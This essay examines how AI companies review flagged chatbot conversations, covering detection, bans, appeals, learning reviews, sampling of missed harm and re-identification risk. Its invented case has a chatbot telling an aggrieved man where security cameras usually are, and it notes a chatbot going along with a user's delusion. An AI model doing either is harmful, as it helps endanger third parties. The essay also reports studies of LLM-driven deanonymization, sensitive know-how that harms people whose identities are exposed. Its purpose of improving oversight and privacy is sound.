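# Reviewing flagged AI conversations: learning from incidents without hindsight bias or re-identification

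## What happens when a conversation is flagged, and what a review adds

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor how people use them. Software scans conversations for signs of threats, fraud, abuse or distress, users send in complaints, and staff come across problems while working. A *flagged conversation* is one marked in any of these ways as a possible violation, harm or failure of the model. A person may then read it and make a *case decision*: dismiss it, warn the user, ban the account, escalate it for closer investigation, or refer it to someone outside the company, such as the police. Someone can later conduct a *learning review*, a slower study of the same conversation, alone or together with many like it, to work out what would have to change to prevent a recurrence.

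Companies make case decisions in large numbers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave neither an earlier figure nor the number of conversations behind this one. Much less information is public about learning reviews.

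### From the flag to the appeal

In an invented case, a man loses his job at the only veterinary clinic in a small harbour town and talks about it with a chatbot for three weeks. At first he wants help with a letter of complaint. Later he writes at night because he can't sleep, and one night he mentions that he has been sitting in his car outside his former manager's house. Nine days after that, he asks whether small clinics tend to have cameras over the staff car park, and adds that the manager is going to find out what it feels like. The chatbot replies that cameras usually cover the entrance and the room where drugs are kept, and tells him to get some rest.

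The fullest public description of what would happen next is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). OpenAI first detects content automatically, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. In the invented case, a classifier flags only the last message. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that a report from outside can start the same process. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents in cloud services, so the share for harmful conversations could be different.

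Next, a trained reviewer reads the conversation. OpenAI asks its reviewers to consider the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, because software can catch a signal and still miss the intent. The judgement about the man in the harbour town depends on this context. His question about cameras, by itself, might come from somebody who wants to fetch his things without meeting anyone, but it looks much worse when read alongside the night in the parked car.

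The reviewer drops conversations that turn out to be low risk or moves them down the queue. If there is a violation, the reviewer can warn the user, limit the account or ban it, and OpenAI says a ban may extend to the user's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones. A small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user has not spelled out a target, a means and a time. OpenAI gives this threshold in its April post but does not list the structured criteria. Suppose the reviewer here bans the account and takes the case no further.

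The man can appeal the ban and add information that the reviewer did not have. If he persuades OpenAI, it reverses the ban. He writes that he only wanted to collect his belongings, but a second reviewer upholds the ban, which closes the case.

Anthropic's published terms have the same basic structure. Its classifiers are versions of Claude, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), and its measures again include warnings and termination. By default, employees cannot open a user's conversations, but designated members of the Trust & Safety team may read them on a need-to-know basis where enforcement requires it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to an appeal form and lists repeated violations and opening an account from an unsupported country among the grounds for a ban.

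Anthropic uses a measure called response steering, which has no counterpart in OpenAI's description. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words) during the conversation. An investigator who finds an odd reply in the transcript therefore has to know whether the model was working under its ordinary instructions at that moment.

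Anthropic has also said less about when it goes to the police. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reported the arrest of a Florida woman after the company passed on a chat in which she allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, retells the arrest report, in which automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported them. OpenAI uses the same stages in the same order. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who does it, how fast, or against what threshold.

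Appeals are the only point in this process where a company routinely learns that it was wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. For the previous half-year, the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, about 3% of those appealed. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The company may have made more mistakes, read appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of accounts; the totals are consistent with all of these. Appeals also reveal only wrongful bans, because nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag.

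### The second reading

A learning review starts from the same text and wants something else from it. The case decision is about this man and what to do about him tonight. The learning review is about the arrangements that produced the conversation and the response to it, and it leaves the ban alone. (If the review turns up a ban that looks plainly wrong, the right thing is to hand it back to the appeals team and carry on.)

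A reviewer who suspects a real threat has to act within hours on whatever is on the screen. A learning review can wait some weeks, and often benefits from waiting, because by then there may be twenty similar conversations to compare with the first. But the evidence has to be saved right away, since the learning review needs a lot that the case reviewer had no use for. Sidhu and colleagues divide this evidence into technical context, such as how the user interacted with the system and what the system did, and organisational context, such as the safeguards on paper and the routes for escalation. In the harbour-town case, that would mean saving the version of the model, its system prompt, the classifier's scores for the messages it let through, the guidance that reviewers had at the time, and a record of how much of the three weeks the reviewer could see.

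The people should be different too. Case decisions need trained reviewers with the authority to ban. A learning review needs people who did not make the decision, because few of us are good at investigating ourselves, and someone who can change the model, the classifier or the guidance. In practice the two jobs compete for the same staff. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes human reviews that both settle edge cases and audit the automated systems. That is fine in principle, but urgent work tends to push out work that can wait. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read, and a team in that position will have time for little besides case decisions.

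Both companies say they learn from what they flag. Anthropic's safeguards staff can work with the training teams to adjust system prompts or update reward models, which score a model's answers during training. OpenAI says it strengthens its models, detection methods, review processes and escalation criteria in response to what it observes. In these accounts, neither company explains how staff use flagged conversations to decide on a particular change.

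The most obvious fault such a review might find is in the model's response, which should not have told an angry man where the cameras usually aren't. The fault may also lie in the detection system, which missed the night in the parked car and reacted nine days later. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a real and more basic gap in detection. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how common disturbing conversations had become. Or the fault may be in the human decision, including the rule the reviewer was applying. This is the disputed point in the Tumbler Ridge case. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had decided an account fell short of its threshold for a police referral before its user became the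 suspect in a mass shooting in Canada.

One conversation can contain all three faults, and a successful case decision can make the others easy to miss. The matter looks settled once the man has lost his account, even though the model still answers questions about car parks.

An *incident* is an event in which a deployed AI system contributed to harm, or behaved in a way that could have. For example, the man uses the model's answer to get into the clinic unseen and smashes it up. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, as when he gets the same answer but goes to bed and never acts on it. Sidhu and colleagues show that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harms. The broader definition is better for learning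 because the model makes the same mistake in both cases, and near misses let a company find it before anyone gets hurt.

### What hospitals and aviation can and can't lend

People who want to learn from incidents usually look to aviation and medicine. In both, skilled staff run complicated systems under time pressure, and serious failures are too rare for anyone to learn enough from personal experience. People in aviation recognized early that finding the cause of a crash and deciding whom to blame are separate tasks, and the international rules on accident investigation keep them apart. Hospitals later adopted much of this approach, but the results have often been disappointing. Mature high-risk fields also routinely collect reports of near misses, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

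The comparison has limits, though, and some favour the AI company. A surgeon who misreads a scan harms one patient, while a model that handles the camera question badly will tend to do so for anyone who asks something similar, across millions of users, until the company changes it. A single odd conversation may therefore deserve far more attention than its own consequences justify. This repetition also makes incidents hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same failure, repeated across many people, is one incident or many.

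The evidence also differs. Hospital investigators have to reconstruct events from notes and tired people's memories, whereas reviewers of a flagged conversation have every word from both sides. This is a great advantage, but the transcript can mislead because it doesn't show what the man did after he closed the window.

Staff can run the model again on the recorded conversation, either unchanged or with one element altered, which is called *replay*. For example, they could delete the three weeks of grievance and see whether the model still answers the question about the cameras. This comes close to repeating an operation on the same patient without the mistake, which is impossible in surgery.

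Reviewers in this field are prone to much the same biases as those in older fields. *Hindsight bias* is judging an event to have been more predictable than it was because one knows that it happened. For example, a reader who knows that a man attacked his manager finds menace in his letter of complaint, which would otherwise have looked ordinary. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision to be better or worse because of how things turned out. Suppose two reviewers ban two users on equally thin evidence. Their manager criticizes only the reviewer whose user later hurt somebody, calling the decision careless.

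### Why fairness and privacy pull apart

The obvious protection against both biases is to give the judge everything the original reviewer had and withhold the outcome. But this conflicts with the other duty of a review, to protect the people in the text. *De-identification* means removing or altering details so that a text no longer points to a particular person. For example, the harbour town becomes "a town" and the veterinary clinic becomes "a workplace". *Re-identification* means working out who such a text is about or who wrote it. A neighbour might read the altered version, remember who lost a job that spring, and recognise the man.

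An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* shows both in a milder form. The company separated flagged content from the user's ID before training on it, but kept the right to rejoin them to enforce its rules. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, indicates in *Anthropic Privacy Policy* that the 2026 terms keep that right. Removing the ID still leaves the clinic, the harbour and the manager's house in the text.

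Those details are also needed to judge the case fairly. Without the clinic and the lost job, the man's question about cameras looks like idle curiosity, and the reviewer who banned him looks heavy-handed. But if the details stay in, anyone from the town can identify both him and his manager, who never used the chatbot or agreed to anything.

The conflict is fairly mild when the company decides the case, since few people read the text and the company must know whose account to close. It grows as the conversation is passed to investigators, then to engineers who want it as a test case, and eventually perhaps to the public. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with "anonymized examples" of violence-related harm. Rijo describes one of the company's referrals using press coverage that gives the accused man's age, occupation and home state, and his son's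 age, but not his name. His neighbours could probably identify him from those details.

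## Choosing which conversations to review

No company could give every flagged conversation a learning review. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child exploitation reports, in the same six months, or about 700 a day. A careful review of one conversation might take two people a week, so a team of ten could review perhaps 200 a year, and what it learned would depend heavily on which ones it chose.

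The published totals don't show how many conversations are available to review. Ban totals count accounts, and an account can hold one conversation or hundreds. Totals of enforcement actions are even harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company sometimes takes several actions on one piece of content and counts each separately, and it includes warnings in its count of suspensions.

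### What the flags leave out

Flagged conversations are a biased sample of what goes wrong. Detectors find what their makers built them to find, so OpenAI's investigators could not have used fraud flags to learn how common distress was. People then choose which flagged conversations to review, and they tend to start with cases that ended in an arrest or a newspaper story.

The first problem can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the 10,899 flags are correct. Statisticians call this share the detector's *precision*. It is low because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one. If harm were ten times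 as common, the same detector would have a precision of about 47%.

At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged conversations would take one person about a year, which is manageable for a company. The 100 harmful conversations that the detector missed are harder to find because they are scattered among almost 10 million unflagged ones, or roughly one in every 100,000. If reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, they would have about a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones.

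Finding no misses in the sample would not be very reassuring either. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample of 10,000 is still compatible with about 3,000 misses in the whole month. With 3,000 misses, the detector would be catching 23% of the harm instead of 90%, and the company could not tell from the sample which figure was right.

### Searching the unflagged conversations

Most detectors score each conversation, and the company flags everything above some threshold. If the detector works reasonably well, many of its misses will have scored just below that threshold, so it makes sense to read more of the conversations in that range. The table divides the same unflagged conversations into three score bands, again with invented numbers, and spreads the same 10,000 readings across them.

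| Detector score | Unflagged conversations | Misses among them | Conversations read | Misses the readers can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 60 | 6,000 | 7.2 |
| Middling | 950,000 | 25 | 3,000 | 0.08 |
| Low | about 9 million | 15 | 1,000 | 0.002 |

The readers now find about seven misses instead of 0.1, for the same work. They can also estimate the total if they weight each miss by the number of conversations in its band divided by the number they read. They read 6,000 of the 50,000 conversations in the top band, so each miss they find there represents about 8.3 misses, and seven suggest a total of about 58 in that band. A single miss found in the lowest band would represent about 9,000. That estimate would be nearly useless, but the conversation would be worth studying because it would show a kind of harm that the detector barely detects.

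There is reason to keep reading a few low-scoring conversations, even though very few of them reveal a problem, because a detector can miss a serious one. In the harbour-town case, the man who sat in his car outside his manager's house sent a message that night with no threat and no violent words. A detector trained on threats might have scored it close to zero.

A company can also have software do most of the reading. Sidhu and colleagues describe AI providers running fast classifiers during the conversation, slower and more demanding ones on whatever those flag, and periodic checks of the stored logs. Suppose the company runs a slower classifier over a random million *unflagged* conversations, which would contain about ten misses. If it catches eight of them and wrongly marks 0.05% of the rest, people would read 508 conversations to find eight misses. Staff would also see the private conversations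 of about 500 people instead of 10,000. This only works if the second classifier fails on different conversations from the first, and two classifiers trained on the same examples probably miss many of the same conversations.

### How much reporting systems miss

Hospitals learned how much harm they were missing by reviewing records that nobody had reported. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals...* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from October 2004 at three large American hospitals: the hospitals' own voluntary reporting, an automated scan of discharge codes, and the Global Trigger Tool. With the Global Trigger Tool, nurses and pharmacists search finished charts for clues, such as an antidote or an order to stop a drug, and follow up each clue to see whether the patient came to harm. A physician then examines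 the result.

The three methods found 393 harmful events: the trigger tool found 354, the discharge codes 35 and the voluntary reports 4. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so neglect doesn't explain the result. At one hospital, physicians also led a complete review of the same patients' records. The trigger tool had identified 94.9% of the patients who were harmed according to that review, and voluntary reporting had identified none. Classen and colleagues did not assess whether the harm was preventable, so reviewing some of the 354 events may have taught little. Even so, a hospital that relied on voluntary reports to choose its reviews would have had only about 1% of the known harmful events to choose from.

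American hospitals have improved since then, but not enormously. According to a memo by HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, hospitals had failed to capture 86% of harm events in its 2012 report and 49% in its 2025 report. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes the later study. The inspectors had already identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and in 2023 they collected answers from 154 hospitals about 266 of these events. The hospitals' systems had not captured 49% of the 266, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%.

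The hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. For 46% of the missed events, staff recorded nothing because they did not consider the event harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of the failure to narrow definitions of harm. An AI company can easily make the same mistake. If its guidance covers only threats and fraud, reviewers have no category for a conversation in which the model goes along with someone's delusion.

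*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms were also more common for generative AI, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Chen and colleagues point out that many of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service.

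Only 14.5% of the incidents that the team classified by symptom involved bad output from the model, but users were often the ones who noticed those. The likely reason, which also applies to conversations, is that monitors that count failed requests miss answers that are fluent and prompt but terrible.

Reports from people therefore give a company a partly independent way to estimate what its detector misses. Suppose users report 50 conversations that turn out to be harmful, and the detector had already flagged 45 of them. That suggests it catches about 90% of harmful conversations. If it had flagged only 20, the figure would be 40%, and the 900 harmful conversations it caught would imply a total of 2,250. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But users mostly report obvious harm, which detectors are also best at catching, so this method will tend to overestimate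 the share the detector catches.

### By severity or by what there is to learn

The simplest rule for choosing among known cases is to review those with the worst outcomes, and it is easy to defend to a regulator or a bereaved family. But the outcome of a conversation depends partly on luck and on things the company never sees, so the worst outcomes may not come from the worst failures. England's National Health Service (NHS) used a similar rule for more than a decade and then dropped it.

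Under the old Serious Incident Framework, in force from 2010 until the NHS phased it out in 2023, hospitals had to investigate every incident that met a definition almost two pages long. The definition mentioned the potential for learning, but its criteria mainly concerned harm, such as an unexpected or avoidable death. For *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff about the policy at six NHS trusts, the organisations that provide care. These trusts were recording between 8,000 and 19,000 incidents a year. Because the policy tied effort to severity, investigations arrived irregularly, and there were often too few staff to do them. Harm levels and closing dates took up attention that should have gone to learning. The researchers describe an "industry of investigations" at risk of becoming a box-ticking exercise.

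NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (PSIRF), introduced in 2022, abolished the "serious incident" category and its threshold. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) describes how a hospital plans its reviews instead. The hospital first works out how many reviews its trained staff can do. It then uses its incident records, complaints and data on inequalities to list its main safety problems, and notes which ones it is already working on. Finally, it decides how it will respond to each type of incident and publishes the plan. It revisits the plan every 12 to 18 months and keeps some capacity for unexpected problems.

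The choice depends mostly on how well the hospital understands the factors behind a type of incident, and whether it is already addressing them. If it understands them poorly and has little work under way, it should study the incident. If it understands them well and is checking that its improvements work, it may only record the next incident and talk to the people affected. The time saved goes into the improvements. Some rules still depend on severity, such as the requirement to fully investigate a death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. However, since the September 2025 version of the guide, "never events", which are listed mistakes that should not happen at all, require only a proportionate response.

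An AI company could apply the same test. Suppose the model has told fifteen angry users where security cameras usually point, and engineers are already testing a fix. A sixteenth case needs little more than a log entry unless it differs from the others. But suppose the model urges a calm user to confront his manager, for no visible reason, and the user ignores it. That conversation deserves a full review even though nobody was harmed, because no one can explain the model's response.

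The evidence on how PSIRF has worked is mixed and rather thin. In October 2025, HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, published *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, for which it interviewed 18 of its own staff who teach and work with hospital staff. The interviewees reported that hospitals were doing fewer investigations and that hospital staff welcomed this. One compared the old system to "a bit of a sausage factory". They also reported that hospitals sometimes chose between a full investigation and a short structured discussion with very little information. They said the short discussion had become the usual choice, partly because people saw it as quicker. They added that coroners often expected a full report for an inquest, which put pressure on hospitals to investigate cases that were not priorities in their own plans.

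General practices had a similar experience in a two-year trial with volunteer teams. Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) found that staff liked the principles but struggled to define a "proportionate" response. Neither HSSIB nor the Health Innovation Network measured whether patients were safer. The national evaluation, the Response Study, was due to run until May 2026, and its remit includes the policy's impact. For now, the case for choosing by learning value rests on reasoning and on the failings of the old rule.

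The argument seems right, but unless "potential for learning" is clearly defined, the person choosing can take it to mean whatever is interesting, quick to review or unlikely to embarrass the company. The team can partly prevent this by writing down, before the review begins, why it chose each conversation and why it passed over any serious cases. For companies, lawsuits and press coverage play a role like the coroner's. It would be sensible to set aside separate time for the cases they raise, since otherwise those cases will take over the programme.

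### Random draws and clusters

A random sample requires no judgement about which conversations are interesting, so it is a useful check on every other selection rule. It works well for flags that reviewers dismissed, which never come up on appeal. Suppose reviewers dismissed 9,800 of the 10,899 flags in the example above, and a second reader checks a random 200 of these and thinks four were real. That 2% rate implies about 196 wrongful dismissals in the month, nearly twice the number of harmful conversations that the detector missed. The estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500. Still, the company would have reason to examine its reviewers' guidance at least as closely as its classifier.

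Overturned bans are another readily available source of conversations to review, since the company has already admitted each mistake. They aren't representative of all wrongful bans, because most banned users never appeal, and those who do may be more confident or write better English.

Many flags resemble one another, so a team can also choose a cluster of similar conversations and review them together. A cluster might contain every conversation that month in which somebody with a grievance asked about the layout of another person's workplace. Peerally, Carr and colleagues argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017) that studying incidents one at a time makes it hard for an organisation to see how exposed it is to a repeat. Each general practice in the English trial had too few incidents to notice trends, whereas a large AI company has more clusters than it can examine.

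The biggest cluster may matter less than a smaller one. Three thousand flags on people writing crime novels mostly show that the detector can't recognise fiction, a flaw worth fixing but one that reviewers can understand without reading every conversation. Software that groups conversations by wording will also separate cases that belong together, such as the same bad answer given in two languages, or about a school and a clinic. A team reviewing a cluster should read a few typical conversations, then some unusual ones at its edges, and then search for the same behaviour outside it.

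### Near misses and ordinary conversations

To find near misses, a team has to select conversations by what the model did and ignore what the user did next. In the harbour-town case, the team would collect every conversation in which the model gave an angry person useful details about security, whether or not anyone later broke in.

A team that reads only failures, however many, can't tell which of their features are unusual. Suppose it reviews 20 conversations in which the model gave such details, and 16 of them (80%) had been running for more than two weeks. The team then pulls 40 conversations in which equally angry users asked similar questions and the model declined to help. Of these, 31 (78%) had also been running for more than two weeks, so length probably has little to do with the failures. Without the comparison, the team might have concluded that long conversations make the model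 less careful. But the user's last message contained no sign of anger in 14 of the 20 failures and in only 8 of the 40 comparison cases. The team can now investigate whether the model relies too much on the latest message and gives too little weight to earlier ones.

Epidemiologists call this a case-control design, and they have learned to pick the controls carefully. The comparison conversations should come from the same month, model version and kind of request. The team should pick them without looking at the feature it wants to investigate, so that they show how common that feature is when the model behaves well. If the team had matched the conversations on length, it could not have discovered whether length mattered. Even a large difference is only a lead, because users who hide their anger may differ from the others in other ways.

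In a related practice, NHS England tells hospitals to supplement any review of an incident with a study of "everyday work", which means watching how staff do a task on an ordinary day, including the adjustments they make that aren't in any written procedure. For an AI company, everyday work includes how reviewers clear hundreds of flags in a shift and how much of a three-week conversation they have time to open. A reviewer who missed the night in the parked car may have been working the same way as the rest of the team.

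Reviewing comparison cases raises a privacy concern that reviewing failures mostly doesn't, because many of the people in them did nothing to attract attention. Some were upset and asked a question that the model handled well. The team should take no more of these conversations than the comparison needs. In the example above, it could have software record the length of all 40 conversations and whether the last message in each sounded angry. People would then read only the handful where the software's result was uncertain.

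## Why removing names does not make a conversation anonymous

To study the conversations it has chosen, a team has to copy them somewhere several people can read them, and the usual precaution is to remove the names first. In the harbour-town case, a neighbour could still recognise the man from the clinic and the lost job.

A *direct identifier*, such as a name, phone number or email address, points to one person by itself. An *indirect identifier*, such as a job, town or illness, doesn't name anyone but narrows down who the person can be. Direct identifiers mostly follow recognisable patterns, so software can look for them, although it doesn't always find them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which one trained model found only 39% of the names, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Indirect identifiers have no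 such pattern, because almost any detail can be one, depending on what else the text contains and who reads it.

### Two standards built for tables

The best-known rules for de-identification come from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They apply to hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, and don't cover most chatbot conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) points out that people who keep chat logs often follow the same approach anyway. The main explanation of the rules, the US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (HHS, 2012), describes two ways to comply.

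Under *Safe Harbor*, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, account numbers, full-face photographs, places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. A record that gives someone's occupation as former president of the state university would fail this second condition, even though occupation isn't one of the 18.

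Under *expert determination*, a person with statistical training judges that the expected recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the reasoning. HHS sets no number for "very small" and notes that some experts put a time limit on their certificates because technology and public information change. HHS also accepts that some risk remains under both methods.

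Both methods suit structured records. The worked examples in the guidance are tables with one row per patient and columns for age, sex, postcode and diagnosis. An expert can count how many rows share the same values, then delete a cell or change an age of 36 to "35 to 44" until every row matches at least one other. A conversation has no set columns to compare, and it can include details that nobody would plan a column for, such as the user sitting in a parked car outside a former manager's house.

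The rules do apply to free text, and HHS warns that a doctor's notes on a patient's history or lifestyle may give enough context to identify the patient. But HHS leaves that problem to the "actual knowledge" test, which is fairly weak. Knowing about re-identification studies doesn't count as actual knowledge, so a hospital could know about all the experiments described below and still comply with Safe Harbor.

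Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAT-Bench* that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, text without direct identifiers is only "pseudonymous" and still covered by privacy law. Text counts as anonymous only if it does not identify a person, even indirectly, by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose a conversation contains no names but reveals that the user lives in a city of 500,000. He has an occupation that 1 in 2,000 people share, belongs to an age band containing 1 in 5, and lost a job in the past year, as 1 in 100 people did. The expected number of people who fit is:

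500,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/5 × 1/100 = 0.5

Filtering by occupation leaves 250 people, adding the age band leaves 50, and adding the lost job leaves an average of 0.5, or about fifty people across a hundred such cities. At least one person in this city must fit, because he wrote the conversation. The expected number of other people who fit is also about 0.5, so there is a 61% chance that he is the only one. Someone who picked at random from those who fit would be right about 79% of the time.

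The multiplication assumes that the details are independent, but people in one occupation often differ from the rest of the city in their ages and in how often they lose their jobs. If a large employer in the trade had closed, perhaps 1 in 10 of the 50 people would have lost a job, and five would fit. If the occupation attracts mostly older people and only 1 in 50 is in the user's age band, the expected number falls to 0.05. Krčo and colleagues give the example of chief executives, among whom a woman of 30 stands out far more than a man of 50.

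More precise details also make a person much easier to identify. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a postcode single out about 0.04% of Americans, while full date of birth, sex and the full five-digit postcode single out more than half.

Even when only one person fits the details in a conversation, naming that person requires another source that gives the same details alongside names, such as a voter roll, and a way to match the two. Professional profiles, social media and local news provide such a source for a great many people. The work of matching used to protect them, since a skilled investigator might spend hours on one person, but language models have made it much easier.

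### People whom researchers could find

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. Using a language model that could search the web, Li linked six of the 24 to a specific publication and checked each match by hand. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee, while papers with several authors only narrowed the possibilities. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

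Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

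Consent is a reasonable defence if the participants understood what they had agreed to. Li doubts that they all did, because the interviewer told members of the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A company couldn't use this defence for flagged conversations, because the users never volunteered to have them published.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test on people whose identities the researchers already knew. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the names, links and usernames. An AI agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), at $1 to $4 each. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers also tried 33 of the scientists' interviews that Anthropic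 had published. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, but could not confirm them.

These percentages would greatly overstate the risk to an average chatbot user. The forum users had already posted links to their real names, and Lermen and colleagues say that their edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Scientists leave a public record of papers, and both teams tried to identify only the scientists who had talked about their work. Li's six matches are a quarter of the 24 interviews attempted but only about 5% of all 125 interviews.

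Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, give a better idea of what to expect from a mixed group. They examined all 1,250 interviews, most of them with ordinary workers, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. These matches are uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, and the researchers may also have missed people. But if the rate is roughly right, a company that released a thousand such transcripts would expose about 34 people without knowing which ones.

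So that they could check the models' answers, Wen and Li also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The best five of the 15 model set-ups they tested identified between 47% and 48% of these people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without web access, using only what they had learned in training. The people again had a public presence, so the comparison between models may be more useful than these rates. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one set-up had already identified, a model from April 2025 identified 42% with web search, and one from July 2026 identified 95%. The person behind a text may be hard to identify when a company releases it but easy to identify a year later, and the company can't recall the copies.

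A large pool of candidates offers only limited protection against re-identification. When Lermen and colleagues matched professional profiles to forum accounts at 90% precision, the share of profiles they matched correctly fell only from 68% to 55% as the number of candidate accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000.

Wrong matches can also do harm. A mistake that would be embarrassing with a scientist's interview could, with a flagged conversation, attribute a threat of violence to someone who has never used the chatbot.

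### How much the tools remove

Krčo and colleagues built a benchmark that scores anonymisation tools by how many people could still be identified afterwards. Most earlier tests measured the share of identifiers that a tool removed, which can be misleading. A tool that deletes nine common details but misses one rare one would score 90%, even though the rare detail can still identify the person.

The benchmark uses 100 profiles from American census data. For each profile, a language model wrote a medical conversation, a chatbot exchange or a meeting transcript that contained several of the person's details. Each of 12 tools then cleaned the text, and another model guessed the details from the cleaned version. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or enough indirect ones that fewer than five Americans were likely to share them all. The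 table gives the share of people re-identified after cleaning with several of the tools.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details written in an unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Microsoft's Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

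Azure did best on stated details partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text. Where the text only implied the details, the average tool lowered the rate slightly, from 32% to 28%. The researchers chose profiles whose details almost singled out one American, so the figures are useful for comparing tools but don't measure the risk for a typical text.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, in which one model repeatedly tries to guess personal details and another rewrites the text to prevent this. When they gave it the exact list of details to hide, 2% of people remained identifiable from plainly stated details, compared with 56% when they gave it a general-purpose list. Safe Harbor has a similar weakness, because any fixed list covers only the kinds of detail its makers thought of.

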